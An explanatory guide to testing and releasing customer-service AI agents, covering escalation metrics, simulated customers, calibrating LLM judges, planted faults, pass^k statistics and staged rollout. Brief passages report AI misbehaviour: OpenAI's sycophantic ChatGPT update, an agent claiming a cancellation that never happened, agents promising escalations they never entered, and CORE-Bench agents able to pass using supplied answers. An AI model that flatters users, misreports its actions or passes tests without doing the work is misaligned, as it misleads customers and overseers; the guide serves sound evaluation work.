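Escalation recall is the share of required transfers that the agent made, 51 of 60 or 85%. Escalation precision is the share of the agent's transfers that were required, 51 of 72 or 71%. A team needs both measures, because an agent that never transfers anybody would get a perfect score if the team counted only unnecessary transfers, as Nubank did in simulation.

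Recall should stay about the same with real customers if the scenarios resemble real cases, but precision won't, because it also depends on how common each kind of case is. In the test, 30% of the cases needed a person. Suppose the real share is 5%, or 500 out of 10,000 cases. The agent transfers 85% of those 500, or 425. It also transfers 15% of the other 9,500, or 1,425. Only 425 of its 1,850 transfers are required, so precision falls from about 70% in the test to 23%, even though the agent handles each kind of case as well as before.

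Low precision can still be acceptable if missed escalations are expensive enough. Suppose a more cautious version of the agent has a recall of 95% but transfers 25% of the cases it should keep. Out of 10,000 cases, it makes 1,000 more transfers than the old version and avoids 50 missed escalations. At $6 per transfer, the change costs $6,000, which is worthwhile if a missed escalation costs more than $120 on average. The shop would probably pay that much to avoid missing an injury case, but not a refund slightly above $100.

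So the team should report recall for each trigger. If the 60 required transfers are split equally among five triggers, an agent could score the same 85% by transferring 47 of the 48 cases involving injuries, fraud, legal threats and large refunds, but only 4 of the 12 requests for a person. Twelve cases are also too few to test the serious triggers, because an agent that misses one injury in five would still pass all 12 injury cases about 7% of the time.

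A bank's results show why the make-up of the test set matters. In *Helping Customers in Distress*, Atreya, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe an agent at NatWest that asks customers about suspicious payments and sorts their cases into fraud, scams and disputes. A separate model checks for signs that the chat should end, such as the customer being vulnerable or wanting to stop, and directs the customer to a better route, such as a specialist team's phone line. This model's precision and recall on handovers were both above 90%.

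Those are good results, but Atreya and colleagues don't give the number of cases or the share that needed a handover. If half of the test cases needed one, a system with exactly 90% on both measures would have wrongly transferred 10% of the cases that didn't. If only 5% of real cases needed a handover, the same error rates would give a precision of 32%. If the test already had a realistic mix, precision would stay at 90%. The researchers also measured success with a set of trigger phrases, and distressed customers may use other wording.

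Automatic grading won't easily fill that gap. An LLM judge agreed with the bank's experts 79% to 92% of the time on objective qualities such as factual accuracy, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration. The ratings were yes-or-no, so 60% may be little better than guessing. People should therefore grade scenarios where the customer's distress is the reason for the transfer.

### Customers who give up and customers who keep asking

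An agent can make the right decision and still fail to complete the handover. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 132 customer-service cases. In 34 of them the agent must pass the case to a manager, and in five the right action depends on whether the customer insists. Each case ran three times with a neutral simulated customer and once with each of eight others, who differed in what they asked and how they reacted to a refusal. The main comparisons cover 14 models.

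To complete a case, the agent had to make the required lookups, reach the right decision and end the case properly. If it promised an escalation but never entered one, it failed. For 12 of the 14 models, the decision was right in over 90% of conversations, and the type of customer hardly affected this. The big changes were in how the conversations ended:

| Simulated customer | What the table measures | Neutral customer | This customer |
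|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up when refused | Completed, among cases that must go to a manager | 71.6% | 47.7% |
| Asks for the reason | Unnecessary handovers, among approved requests | 3.8% | 31.2% |
| Asks about side effects | Unnecessary handovers, among approved requests | 3.8% | 21.1% |
| Asks for other options | Unnecessary handovers, among approved requests | 3.8% | 14.1% |
| Asks several questions at once | Unnecessary handovers, among approved requests | 3.8% | 11.7% |

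In the cases that had to go to a manager, the agent refused the request, then had to take a callback number and notify the manager. The customer who gave up said "never mind" after the refusal, and many agents let her go. If the company already has the customer's contact details, a team can reduce this risk by having the agent enter the escalation before explaining the refusal.

A customer who had already got what she wanted asked why the problem had happened, but the tool's result showed only that it was an error. Most agents replied that they couldn't see a cause and offered a manager. When Deng and colleagues compared 20 models on one such case, three answered from the tool's result and closed the case, while 17 handed it over. Offering a manager takes up staff time, and the manager may know no more than the agent, though some companies might still regard it as good service.

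A customer's frustration after a refusal had a much smaller effect, lowering completion across all cases by only 0.5 points. A company that tests handovers only with angry customers could therefore miss both larger problems. Its tests should also include a customer who leaves at the first "no" and one who asks "why?" after getting her refund.

The sizes of these effects are less certain than their direction. One model, GPT-6 Luna, played all the customers in the main comparison, and each kind of customer had only one conversation per case. For a single agent, a change in completion was uncertain by about 6 points either way. Completion of the 34 cases ranged from 17.1% for MiniMax M3 with reasoning switched off to 96.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the choice of model mattered more than the type of customer.

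### Timing, destination and summary

Each handover scenario should specify what the agent must do before the transfer, where the case should go and what the person needs to know. For the invented shop, with some invented teams, the conditions could be:

| Trigger | Before the transfer | Destination | The summary must include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | Nothing | Product safety | The product and what happened |
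| Fraud | Nothing | Fraud team | The payment she disputes |
| Legal threat | Nothing | Complaints | What she threatened, and why |
| Refund above $100 | Identity check and order lookup | Refund clerk | The amount, the reason and the delivery date |
| Second request for a person | Nothing | General queue | What she wants and what the agent has tried |

Code can check the timing of a transfer. Once the customer has mentioned her burned hand, the agent should transfer her in its next turn without calling `issue_refund`. If it pays her $64 first, she may think the shop has dealt with her injury. For cases without a fixed trigger, the team can count the messages between the first sign of trouble and the transfer. This delay should be short, because in the Alibaba experiment human help was less effective once customers had expressed frustration. With a large refund, however, the agent should find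 the order before transferring the case, so that the clerk doesn't have to start from the beginning.

To test whether a case reaches the right team, testers name that team in the scenario and use code to check that the case is recorded in its queue. A message from the agent saying "I've passed this to a colleague" isn't enough. Testers should also run each trigger outside opening hours, with a stand-in tool that reports that no staff are available. The agent should then tell the customer when to expect a reply and leave the case in the right queue.

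An agent's main purpose can be to choose where to send a case, as at NatWest. In tests with simulated customers, the agent improved sorting accuracy over the bank's old telephone menu by 20.0% to 30.6%, depending on which of five models it used. When the bank's own experts tried the agent, the improvement was 16.0%. It is unclear which model the experts used, but their smaller improvement is a reason to include people in tests of where the agent sends cases too.

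A poor summary can cancel out the agent's benefit. At the London surgery that Cellan-Jones visited, the AI receptionist took down requests for staff to handle. When a patient asked for medication, it didn't ask which one, so staff had to call the patient back. It also recorded a patient called Peter as "Pizza". The surgery had set up a trial telephone number and spoken to other practices before buying the system, but still decided to drop it. A trial that checks only whether the system answers the call and records a request would miss these errors.

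A better test is to give a member of staff only the agent's handover summary and ask what she would do next. If she has to ask for something the customer already said, the summary fails. If she needs a detail the agent never asked for, the fault is in the agent's questions. Code can check the order numbers and amounts against the records. The summary should also list anything the agent has already done, so that nobody pays the same refund twice.

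The agent shouldn't collect every useful detail before it transfers the customer, though. Two more questions about a $120 refund may save the clerk a call, but a customer with a burned hand should reach a person before answering questions.

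## Checking the graders with human labels and planted faults

Graders make mistakes too. An LLM judge may accept a useless handover summary, and a code-based check may reject a correct refund. A team can find these mistakes by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels, reading transcripts, and planting faults in the agent to see which tests catch them.

### Setting up an LLM judge

Suppose the invented shop wants a judge to decide whether its agent explains refusals clearly.

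1. Give the judge one criterion. Anthropic recommends a separate judge for each quality, so politeness gets its own. "The agent names the rule and the fact that triggers it" is easier to apply than "The explanation is good".
2. Have two experts label the same transcripts separately, with a reason for each verdict. They shouldn't know what the judge decided. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), the human labellers also got exactly the information that the judge had, so a disagreement couldn't come from one side knowing more.
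3. Measure how often the experts agree. If they often disagree, rewrite the criterion before testing the judge.
4. Use some of the labelled transcripts to improve the judge's instructions, and hold back the rest for a final test.
5. Let the judge answer "unknown" when the transcript doesn't contain enough information, and send those cases to a person. Report how many there are, because a judge can look accurate by avoiding every hard case.
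6. Store the judge's model, instructions and output format as one version, and repeat the final test whenever any of them changes.

The percentage of matching labels is a poor measure of agreement when most trials pass. Suppose the shop's experts label 100 transcripts. Both pass 80, both fail 8, and they disagree on 12, six in each direction. They agree on 88%, but each of them passes 86% of the transcripts, and two people who did that at random would agree on 0.86² + 0.14² = 75.9%. Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

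kappa = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.880 − 0.759) ÷ (1 − 0.759) = 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* treats values above 0.8 as high, so the shop's criterion needs work. The 12 disagreements will probably show what is wrong with it. For example, one expert might require the agent to give the delivery date while the other doesn't.

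### How Nubank calibrated its judges

Each of the five pass/fail checks on Nubank's card-delivery agent has its own judge. Three operations analysts labelled every conversation and explained their verdicts, and the majority decided the correct label. The team used 70% of the conversations to develop the judges' instructions and kept 30% for the final test. A stronger model, GPT-5.1, read the judge's mistakes and the analysts' explanations, then proposed better instructions for the judge, GPT-4.1-mini. The paper gives the resulting accuracy for four of the judges:

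| What the judge checks | Labelled conversations | Always giving the commoner answer | Short handwritten instructions | Optimised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | 888 | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Verifying the customer's input | 90 | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Checking the delivery data | 816 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Concise replies | 246 | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

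The handwritten instructions for the second judge did worse than a rule that ignores the conversation and always gives the more common answer. Without labels, the team might have used those instructions for months. The optimised version looks much better, but 30% of 90 conversations is only 27, and it beat that rule by three conversations. The paper estimates that a judge needs a few hundred labels.

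Better instructions also made different models agree more. On the card-reissue question, the kappa between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini rose from 0 to 0.745, and the kappa between GPT-5 and o3 reached 0.950. Agreement between models is weak evidence that their verdicts are right, because they can make the same mistake. GPT-4.1-mini still disagreed with the analysts 18% of the time on this question.

Good results for one judge don't carry over to another. Alcobaça and colleagues write in their later simulation study that each new judge needs its own calibration report.

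### How well judges read transcripts

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 LLM judges against expert labels on 1,302 runs by agents that use websites. Even the most precise judge was too lenient, since only 69.8% of the runs it passed had succeeded. The benchmarks' own code graders were right about 83.8% of the runs they passed, but they were too strict, recognising only 55.9% of the real successes, compared with 83.1% for that judge. The judges were especially bad at spotting unintended side effects. One model's warnings about them were right only about 7% of the time, which is another reason to use code to compare the records.

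Those models are old, and newer judges are probably better. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) asked people to check judges' criticisms of individual steps in retail-service and coding runs. About 88% of the steps flagged by the best judge contained an error, but the judge had correctly explained the error in only about 65%. A developer can use the flags to find the right place in a transcript, but shouldn't rely on the explanations to decide what to fix. The study didn't measure how many errors the judges missed.

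*CompliBench* (2026) planted violations in customer dialogues and found that judges of policy compliance penalised too many compliant messages and missed real violations, mainly because they misjudged which situations a guideline covers. In the invented shop, a judge might fail the agent for explaining the 30-day rule without an identity check, even though the shop requires that check only before the agent shares order details. The judge's instructions should therefore state when each rule applies.

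The best judge model depends on the criterion. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4.1 did better on some measures and GPT-5 on others, so a team should use its own human labels to choose a judge for each criterion.

### Correcting a measured failure rate

A judge with known error rates can still give a good estimate of the overall failure rate. Suppose a judge flags 12% of the shop's trials as failures. On labelled trials, it caught 80% of the true failures and cleared 95% of the good trials. If f is the true failure rate, the flags consist of caught failures and false alarms:

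0.12 = 0.80 × f + 0.05 × (1 − f)

Solving for f gives

f = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.75 = 9.3%.

Out of 1,000 trials, about 93 are failures, and the judge flags 75 of them. It also flags 45 of the 907 good trials, for a total of 120 flags. The correction can't be used to identify which 45 flags are false.

The formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. If the shop measured those rates on 100 failures and 100 good trials, and the judge then graded 1,000 trials, the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 15%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because it applies to nine-tenths of the trials. Labelling 400 good trials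 instead of 100 would narrow the interval to about 5% to 13%.

But the shop could get nearly the same interval without a judge by having people grade 200 random trials. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on public data where people chose between chatbot answers. On that data, none of the seven judges was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. For a single measurement, a team may therefore do better to have people grade trials directly. A judge is worthwhile when it is very accurate, or when the team can reuse the same labels for many measurements.

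### When the correction breaks

The correction is unreliable if the judge is weak, because its denominator, known as Youden's J, is then small. J is 0.75 in the example. If the judge caught only 55% of failures and cleared 60% of good trials, J would be 0.15, and an error of one percentage point in the share of flagged trials would move the estimate by almost seven points. The estimate can be negative if the share of trials the judge flags is lower than its false-alarm rate.

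The correction also fails when the judge's error rates change. Lee and colleagues show that it still works when the failure rate changes, so the labelled set can contain far more failures than real traffic does. But the judge must still catch the same share of failures and clear the same share of good trials. Suppose the shop's next agent writes longer refusals, and the judge now clears only 90% of good trials. The true failure rate is still 9.3%, but the judge flags 16.5% of trials. With the old error rates, the corrected estimate would be 15.4%, and the team might reject a version that is just as good as the last one.

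*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an extreme case in which judges ranked two models in the wrong order. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two judges' raw verdicts put it 11.5 and 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened the false gap to 21.8 and 33.0 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Another method starts from each model's own human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. It ranked the models correctly but exaggerated Gemma's lead to 13–15 points.

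When a team compares two versions of an agent, it should label some trials from each by hand and check that the judge is about equally accurate on both. If it isn't, the team should rely on human labels for that comparison.

The formula also treats the human labels as correct. If the experts misread a rule, the estimate will contain their mistake no matter how many trials the judge grades.

### Why someone must read the transcripts

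The score that rose from 42% to 95% in the first section was Claude Opus 4.5's on CORE-Bench, a set of tasks in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the benchmark's developers, attributes the rise to two changes. Replacing the software around the model with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, raised the score to 78%, and fixing the grading then raised it to 95%.

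The grader accepted answers within a range based on three manual runs. When all three runs gave the same result, the range was a single value, so the grader rejected answers with tiny rounding differences. Other tasks had several valid readings, but the grader accepted only one. The developers regraded eight tasks and removed a ninth because its data was no longer online.

About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from changing the agent, and only 17 points came from repairing the test. However, the older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower with the new software.

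The grading errors were hard to notice while the best agents scored about 20%, because few runs reached a correct but unexpected answer. A team should therefore check its graders again when its agent improves a lot. Graders can also be too generous. According to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), the supplied files often contained the answer to tasks in the easier versions of CORE-Bench, so an agent could pass without doing the work.

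A faulty test can also make a new model look better than it is. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how Marius Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic, tested two models as data analysts. The newer one scored nine points higher. Before reporting this, he read the transcripts and found that the newer model tended to add LIMIT to its database queries, which caps the number of rows returned. The limit happened to avoid a defect in the test software. After he fixed the defect, much of the lead disappeared.

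Transcripts also show why an agent failed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at cybersecurity tasks by agents based on nine models. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off the model provider's policy filter in 30%. A pass rate counts these attempts as failures, but they are weak evidence of what the agents can do. In the invented shop, a filter that blocked messages about burns could look like a missed escalation.

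When a score changes, the team should list the scenarios whose verdicts changed and find the first point where the old and new transcripts differ. It should also read a random sample of passes. Even if the grader made no mistakes in a sample of 30, up to about 10% of all passes could still be wrong, so one clean sample isn't enough for scenarios where a mistake could cause serious harm.

### Planting faults

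Planting a fault can show how well the tests catch one that hasn't happened yet, which human labels can't do. The team breaks one thing on purpose in a copy of the agent, reruns the scenarios on a test database, and records which layers of testing detect the fault.

The table lists the results the invented shop should expect from five planted faults. The first two change the agent's copy of the rules, the next two change its tools, and the last changes its replies.

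| Planted fault | Tool-call checks | Comparison of records | Policy-answer tests | Handover scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the identity check | Catch it | Catches it only if the customer is an impostor | Miss it | Catch it only for large refunds, which need the check before the transfer |
| Raise the refund cap to $500 | Catch it above $100 | Catches it above $100 | Catch it only if the agent states the cap | Catch it above $100 |
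| Return an old policy with a 60-day limit | Miss it, unless they check the delivery date | Catches it for deliveries 31 to 60 days ago | Catch it if they check the version | Miss it |
| Make `transfer_to_human` report success but do nothing | Miss it | Catches it, because the case isn't in the queue | Miss it | Catch it only if they check the queue |
| Add a promise of free exchanges to every reply | Miss it | Misses it | Catch it | Miss it |

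If a layer misses a fault it should catch, either the test is broken or a scenario is missing. The raised cap, for example, will go unnoticed if no customer asks for more than $100. It will also go unnoticed if the tests read the cap from the same file as the agent, because the change affects both the tests and the agent. The team should turn off the production guards for these runs, or a guard may block the $500 refund before the tests compare the records.

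Someone should also check the transcript to confirm that the fault took effect. An agent may keep verifying customers after the rule is removed, in which case there is no failure for the tests to detect.

### Comparing faulty runs with clean ones

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows that planted faults can easily make a bad judge look good. A script produced 100 correct runs of a simulated refund desk with seven tools. Software then made 300 faulty runs, each by changing one step in a correct run. Four of the six kinds of fault, such as refunding without an eligibility check, left the final reply unchanged.

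A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with those four faults, depending on the fault. It couldn't have been detecting the faults, because its input was identical with and without them, and it flagged the matching clean runs just as often. The useful measure is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of their clean versions that it flags, which was zero here. Another judge, based on a smaller model, caught 99% of all faults because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs.

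When Mohammadi told the first model to check every step and gave it the full transcript, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. But it was poor at checking the reply. In 50 runs, the software had added one of four invented statements to the reply. The judge caught a voucher offer all eight times, but caught the other three statements in only one of 42 runs. In one case, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records, and the judge passed the run with 92% confidence. The reply therefore still needs a claim-by-claim check, even when the judge reads the whole transcript.

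Both models were small, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current judges. Planted faults can also be easier to catch than real ones. Mohammadi let a model run the refund desk for 60 cases and found 13 failures, all early stops by the agent. In a later run, the step-checking judge caught 44 of 50 planted early stops but only 6 of the 13 real ones. Teams should therefore copy some of their planted faults from real failed transcripts.

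### What several layers miss together

If one layer misses 20% of failures, adding more layers should help. Three layers that each miss 20%, independently of each other, together miss

0.20 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

Anthropic compares this to slices of Swiss cheese, where a failure that gets through a hole in one slice hits the next. But the calculation works only if the holes are in different places.

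Suppose 5% of the shop's failures come from a rule the whole team has misread, counting the 30 days from the order instead of from delivery. The same mistake is in the developer's tool-call checks, the scenario writer's expected records and the judge's instructions. All three layers miss these failures, so at least 5% get through. If each layer still misses 20% overall, about 5.4% of failures get past all three, nearly seven times the figure for independent layers.

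A fourth layer with the same misreading would lower the miss rate only to 5.1%. Cutting the share missed because of that misreading from 5% to 1% would lower the miss rate to about 1.4%. Scenarios from someone who didn't build the agent are therefore much more useful than another test based on the team's own notes.

Asking the same judge several times has a similar limit. Mohammadi took a majority vote of three verdicts, which tripled the running time without a measurable gain. The vote missed 42 invented statements, and the judge had missed 32 of those all three times.

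Planted faults can measure how much the layers' misses overlap. If the shop plants 100 different faults and each of its three layers misses 20, about one would get past all three if the misses were independent. If six get past, the layers share a weakness, and the team can examine those six faults to find it. The faults the team writes won't include the misread deadline, though, because nobody on the team knows that it is a mistake, so the policy owner or an experienced clerk should write some of the faults.

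## Deciding whether a version may be released

A new version of an agent has to meet fixed requirements and shouldn't be worse than the version it replaces. Chance affects both checks, because an agent can pass a scenario in one trial and fail it in the next.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much an unchanged agent's score varies between runs. It used 60,000 runs on 500 coding tasks, with each agent attempting every task ten times. The gap between an agent's best and worst overall scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across agents, and scores still varied when the model's randomness was set to zero. A 3-point improvement in a single run could therefore be luck.

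### Passing every time

Yao and colleagues, who introduced pass^k (the probability of passing all k trials) with τ-bench, average it over the scenarios. For a scenario with c passes in n trials, they estimate it as

pass^k = C(c,k) ÷ C(n,k),

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. Suppose the invented shop's agent passes the kettle scenario in six of eight trials. There are 56 ways to choose three of the eight trials, and 20 of them contain only passes, so pass^3 is 20/56, or 35.7%. Cubing the observed 75% would give 42.2%, but that method overestimates pass^3 on average, because a lucky set of trials raises the cube by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

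Two agents with the same average can have different values of pass^k. If an agent has a 75% chance of passing every scenario, its pass^3 is 42%. A second agent that always passes half of the scenarios and has a 50% chance of passing each of the rest also averages 75%, but its pass^3 is (100% + 12.5%) ÷ 2, or 56%. The second agent is easier to use safely, because the company can send the scenarios it sometimes fails to staff.

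Real agents' failures tend to be concentrated in certain tasks. In CRM-Agent-Bench, Gemini 3.8 Flash had a pass^3 of 78.2%, compared with the 62.5% expected if failures were spread evenly across tasks. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents passed 34.4% of trials and had a pass^5 of 15.5%, compared with 0.5% for an even spread.

Princeton's airline leaderboard also measures consistency, on a scale from 0, for an agent that passes each task half the time, to 1, for an agent whose result on each task never changes. One agent passed 65.4% of trials with a consistency of 0.31, and another passed 59.2% with 0.65. A company might reasonably prefer the second. But consistency alone is not enough, since a third agent scored 0.69 while passing only 32.1% of trials, largely because it failed the same tasks each time.

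A customer's chance of success is still the average pass rate, but the team needs pass^k to find out how many kinds of cases the agent handles reliably.

### How many trials does a claim need?

If an agent skipped the identity check in 1% of cases, the chance of 300 independent trials without a failure would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. After 300 trials without a failure, a team can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

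These trials have to cover different situations. A team that runs ten scenarios 30 times each learns a lot about those ten but little about new ones. An agent that handles all ten perfectly could still fail in up to 26% of similar situations, at the same level of confidence. Anthropic adds that trials aren't independent if they fail because of a shared limit in the test environment, such as too little memory.

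Suppose the team can afford 600 trials of the second agent above, which always passes half of the scenarios and passes the rest half of the time. The standard error of its average pass rate depends on how the team divides the trials:

| Scenarios | Trials of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 5.8 points |
| 200 | 3 | 2.3 points |
| 600 | 1 | 1.8 points |

The middle option is a good compromise, because one trial per scenario can't reveal inconsistency.

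A clean result is also much weaker evidence if the team repeats a failed test until it passes. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If the team runs the full set of 300 trials three times, the chance of at least one clean result is 53%. After a failure, the team should change the agent or show that the test was wrong before trying again.

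### Comparing two versions

Suppose the invented shop runs its current agent and a new version on the same 200 scenarios. The new version fails 14 that the current one passes, and passes 6 that the current one fails. The results match on the other 180, so the new version's pass rate is 4 percentage points lower.

The exact form of McNemar's test, which compares paired results, uses only the 20 scenarios that changed. If the versions were equally good, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would be about 0.12. The drop therefore isn't statistically significant at the usual level of 0.05. This doesn't show that the new version is as good, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 8 points worse to slightly better.

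In *AGO AI Quality Gate*, Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026) simulated how often such comparisons go wrong. A simple rule released any version that scored no more than 3 points below the old one. With 200 cases, it released 29% of the versions that were really 5 points worse. A stricter rule, based on the estimated probability of a real decline, released 22% of them. The stricter rule also held back 24% of the versions that were just as good as the old one, compared with 18% for the simple rule. The simulation treated the two versions' results as independent, so a paired comparison could do better.

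The test conditions must also stay the same. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that deployment decisions vary with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge.

Whatever the p-value, someone has to read all 14 new failures. Suppose that nine are refusals without a reason, four are errors in the scenarios, and in one the agent gives out order details before checking identity. The last failure should block the release, even if the overall score had risen. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, Song (2026) constructs an example in which a new version raises the score from 91.0% to 93.5% but publishes three product reviews containing personal data. Song reports seeing this pattern repeatedly in practice.

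The team can rerun the nine poor refusals to see which were due to chance. It shouldn't use reruns to excuse the identity failure, because a breach in one trial out of ten could mean a breach for one customer in ten.

### A release rule for the shop

The invented shop could use these limits:

| Measure | Limit | Who decides if the version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and forbidden calls | No failures in at least 300 varied trials, with the production guards off | Nobody; the release stops |
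| Injury, fraud and legal-threat handovers | No missed escalations | Nobody; the release stops |
| Other required handovers | At least 95% transferred | Policy owner |
| Unnecessary escalations | At most 15% of the cases the agent should finish | Head of customer service |
| Answers in which every claim has support | At least 95% | Policy owner |
| pass^3 over all scenarios | At least 85% | Head of customer service |
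| Average cost per conversation | At most $0.50 | Head of customer service |
| Delay | 95% of replies within ten seconds | Head of customer service |

Song similarly requires a pass^k of 100% for safety rules and suggests about 95% for quality, with three to five trials per case. With few scenarios, the 95% is only a rough guide. If the shop checks 200 answers and finds that 190 are fully supported, the version meets the limit, but the true rate could easily be 92%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 95%, the shop would need 196 of the 200 answers to be fully supported.

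Limits that allow no failures need accurate graders, which is another reason to use code to grade identity and forbidden calls. An LLM judge that wrongly fails 1% of good trials has a 95% chance of reporting at least one false failure in 300 good trials, so it would block almost every release.

The rule also has to cover missing results. Zeloni and colleagues' system, which an IT consultancy uses with its clients, can release a version, send it for human review, block it or mark it as impossible to evaluate. If a log is missing or the LLM judge returns unusable output, the system never counts the case as a pass. The judge can block a version only after the consultancy has checked the judge against human labels from the client's field.

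### One combined score or separate limits?

A combined score makes it easy to rank versions, but a strength in one area can hide a serious failure in another. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and set a separate, hard constraint that it must not decline.

Even a score for safety alone can hide violations. On Princeton's leaderboard, this score combines how often an agent breaks rules and how severely. One agent's score rounds to 1.00, although about 1% of its runs contained a violation. In the shop, that could mean an identity breach in one conversation out of a hundred.

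Setting a separate limit for each measure can also reveal a problem that an average would dilute. The case study in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a system that used five measures to decide on each release. One of them, evidence coverage, was the main sign of severe declines.

Each extra limit makes it more likely that a good version will be rejected by chance. If a good version has an independent 5% chance of missing each of ten limits, it will miss at least one about 40% of the time. A company should therefore let only a few measures block a release automatically. It can use a combined score to choose between versions that meet all the limits.

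A team can test its release rule by deliberately adding faults to the agent and checking whether the rule rejects the faulty versions. In *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), removing safety rules from the instructions of a ticket-handling agent lowered its policy pass rate by 97 and 93 percentage points on two sets of tickets, and the release check rejected it both times. The check also rejected a version with a subtler fault that lowered the rate by 8 and 2 points. With 60 tickets in each set, 2 points is about one ticket, so a check this sensitive might also reject harmless versions. Running it several times on an unchanged agent would show whether it does.

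### Exceptions and records

In the invented shop, nobody can grant an exception to the first two limits. If the team thinks a test is wrong, it repairs the test and reruns both versions. It can also release a more limited agent, such as one without `issue_refund`. For the other limits, the person named in the table can grant an exception in writing, with an end date. The developer who made the change can't approve the exception. Song applies the same principle to software that improves agents automatically, which must not change the criteria it has to meet.

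For every decision, the shop keeps:

- the exact versions of the model, instructions, tools, policy text, scenarios and graders
- all results, including those of failed and repeated runs
- the new failures, with a reader's verdict on each
- any exception, with the approver's name, the reason and the end date
- the version to restore if something goes wrong.

Zeloni and colleagues also store a copy of the test data and settings with a digital fingerprint, so a later edit can't change the evidence for an old decision.

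### From shadow running to full release

The limits can be looser while people still check the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, yet unacceptable if it acts alone. A staged release starts with the agent as an assistant, so the team can gather evidence before letting it act alone.

In shadow running, the new version receives live cases, but nobody acts on its output. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes this for high-risk uses. The invented shop could give its new invoice agent every real invoice, connect it to a stand-in payment tool, and compare its decisions with the clerks'. In chat, customers never see the new agent's messages, so the team can compare only its next message, as when replaying old conversations.

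Next, staff approve the agent's actions. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a support system in which a model proposes actions and operators accept or correct them. To save time, the model can carry out harmless actions itself, while operators approve the critical ones. In the shop, the agent could look up orders on its own but would need a clerk's approval before paying a refund.

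The new version then handles a small share of traffic without approval. According to *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Nubank starts with 1–5% and watches customer ratings, escalations and errors. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends 5–10% for 24 to 48 hours after a change to the instructions.

Two days may be enough for a large company but not for a small one. If the shop has 10,000 conversations a month, 5% of its traffic over two days is only 33 conversations. Even if all 33 go well, the failure rate could be as high as 9%. The shop would need 18 days to collect 300 conversations.

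If the small release goes well, an A/B test can measure whether the new version is better, as Nubank's live tests did, but only on what the company chose to record. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT too eager to please. Automated tests looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025, saw the problem within two days, and began restoring the old version on 28 April. The company now treats behaviour problems as a reason to block a release even when A/B results are good. A refund agent that ignored the 30-day limit could also do well in an A/B test, because customers would probably like it.

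The team should decide in advance what will trigger a rollback to the previous version. One confirmed identity breach could be enough, while a rise in cost might only stop the release from expanding. Song recommends restoring all components together, since an old model may work badly with instructions written for a new one. OpenAI's full rollback took about 24 hours, so the shop also needs a quick way to switch off refunds or send every customer to staff. A rollback doesn't recover money, so someone has to find the affected customers and correct their cases.

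An agent can also go back to an earlier stage. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that help run IT systems, recommends returning an agent to shadow running if unsupported actions become more common.

### Which changes need which tests?

| Change | What the shop reruns |
|---|---|
| Model, including an update by its provider | Every test, then every release stage |
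| Instructions, or settings such as how long the model reasons | Every test, then a small share of traffic |
| Tool description or back-end code | All scenarios that use the tool, including tool errors, plus all identity and forbidden-call tests |
| Policy text | Policy-answer and search tests, scenarios that depend on the changed rule, plus all identity and forbidden-call tests |
| LLM judge | Its comparison with human labels, then the grading of both versions' transcripts |
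| Simulated customer | All conversations, with both versions |

When the policy changes, the team must update the expected results first. Otherwise an agent that correctly applies a new 14-day limit will fail a test still based on the old 30-day limit.

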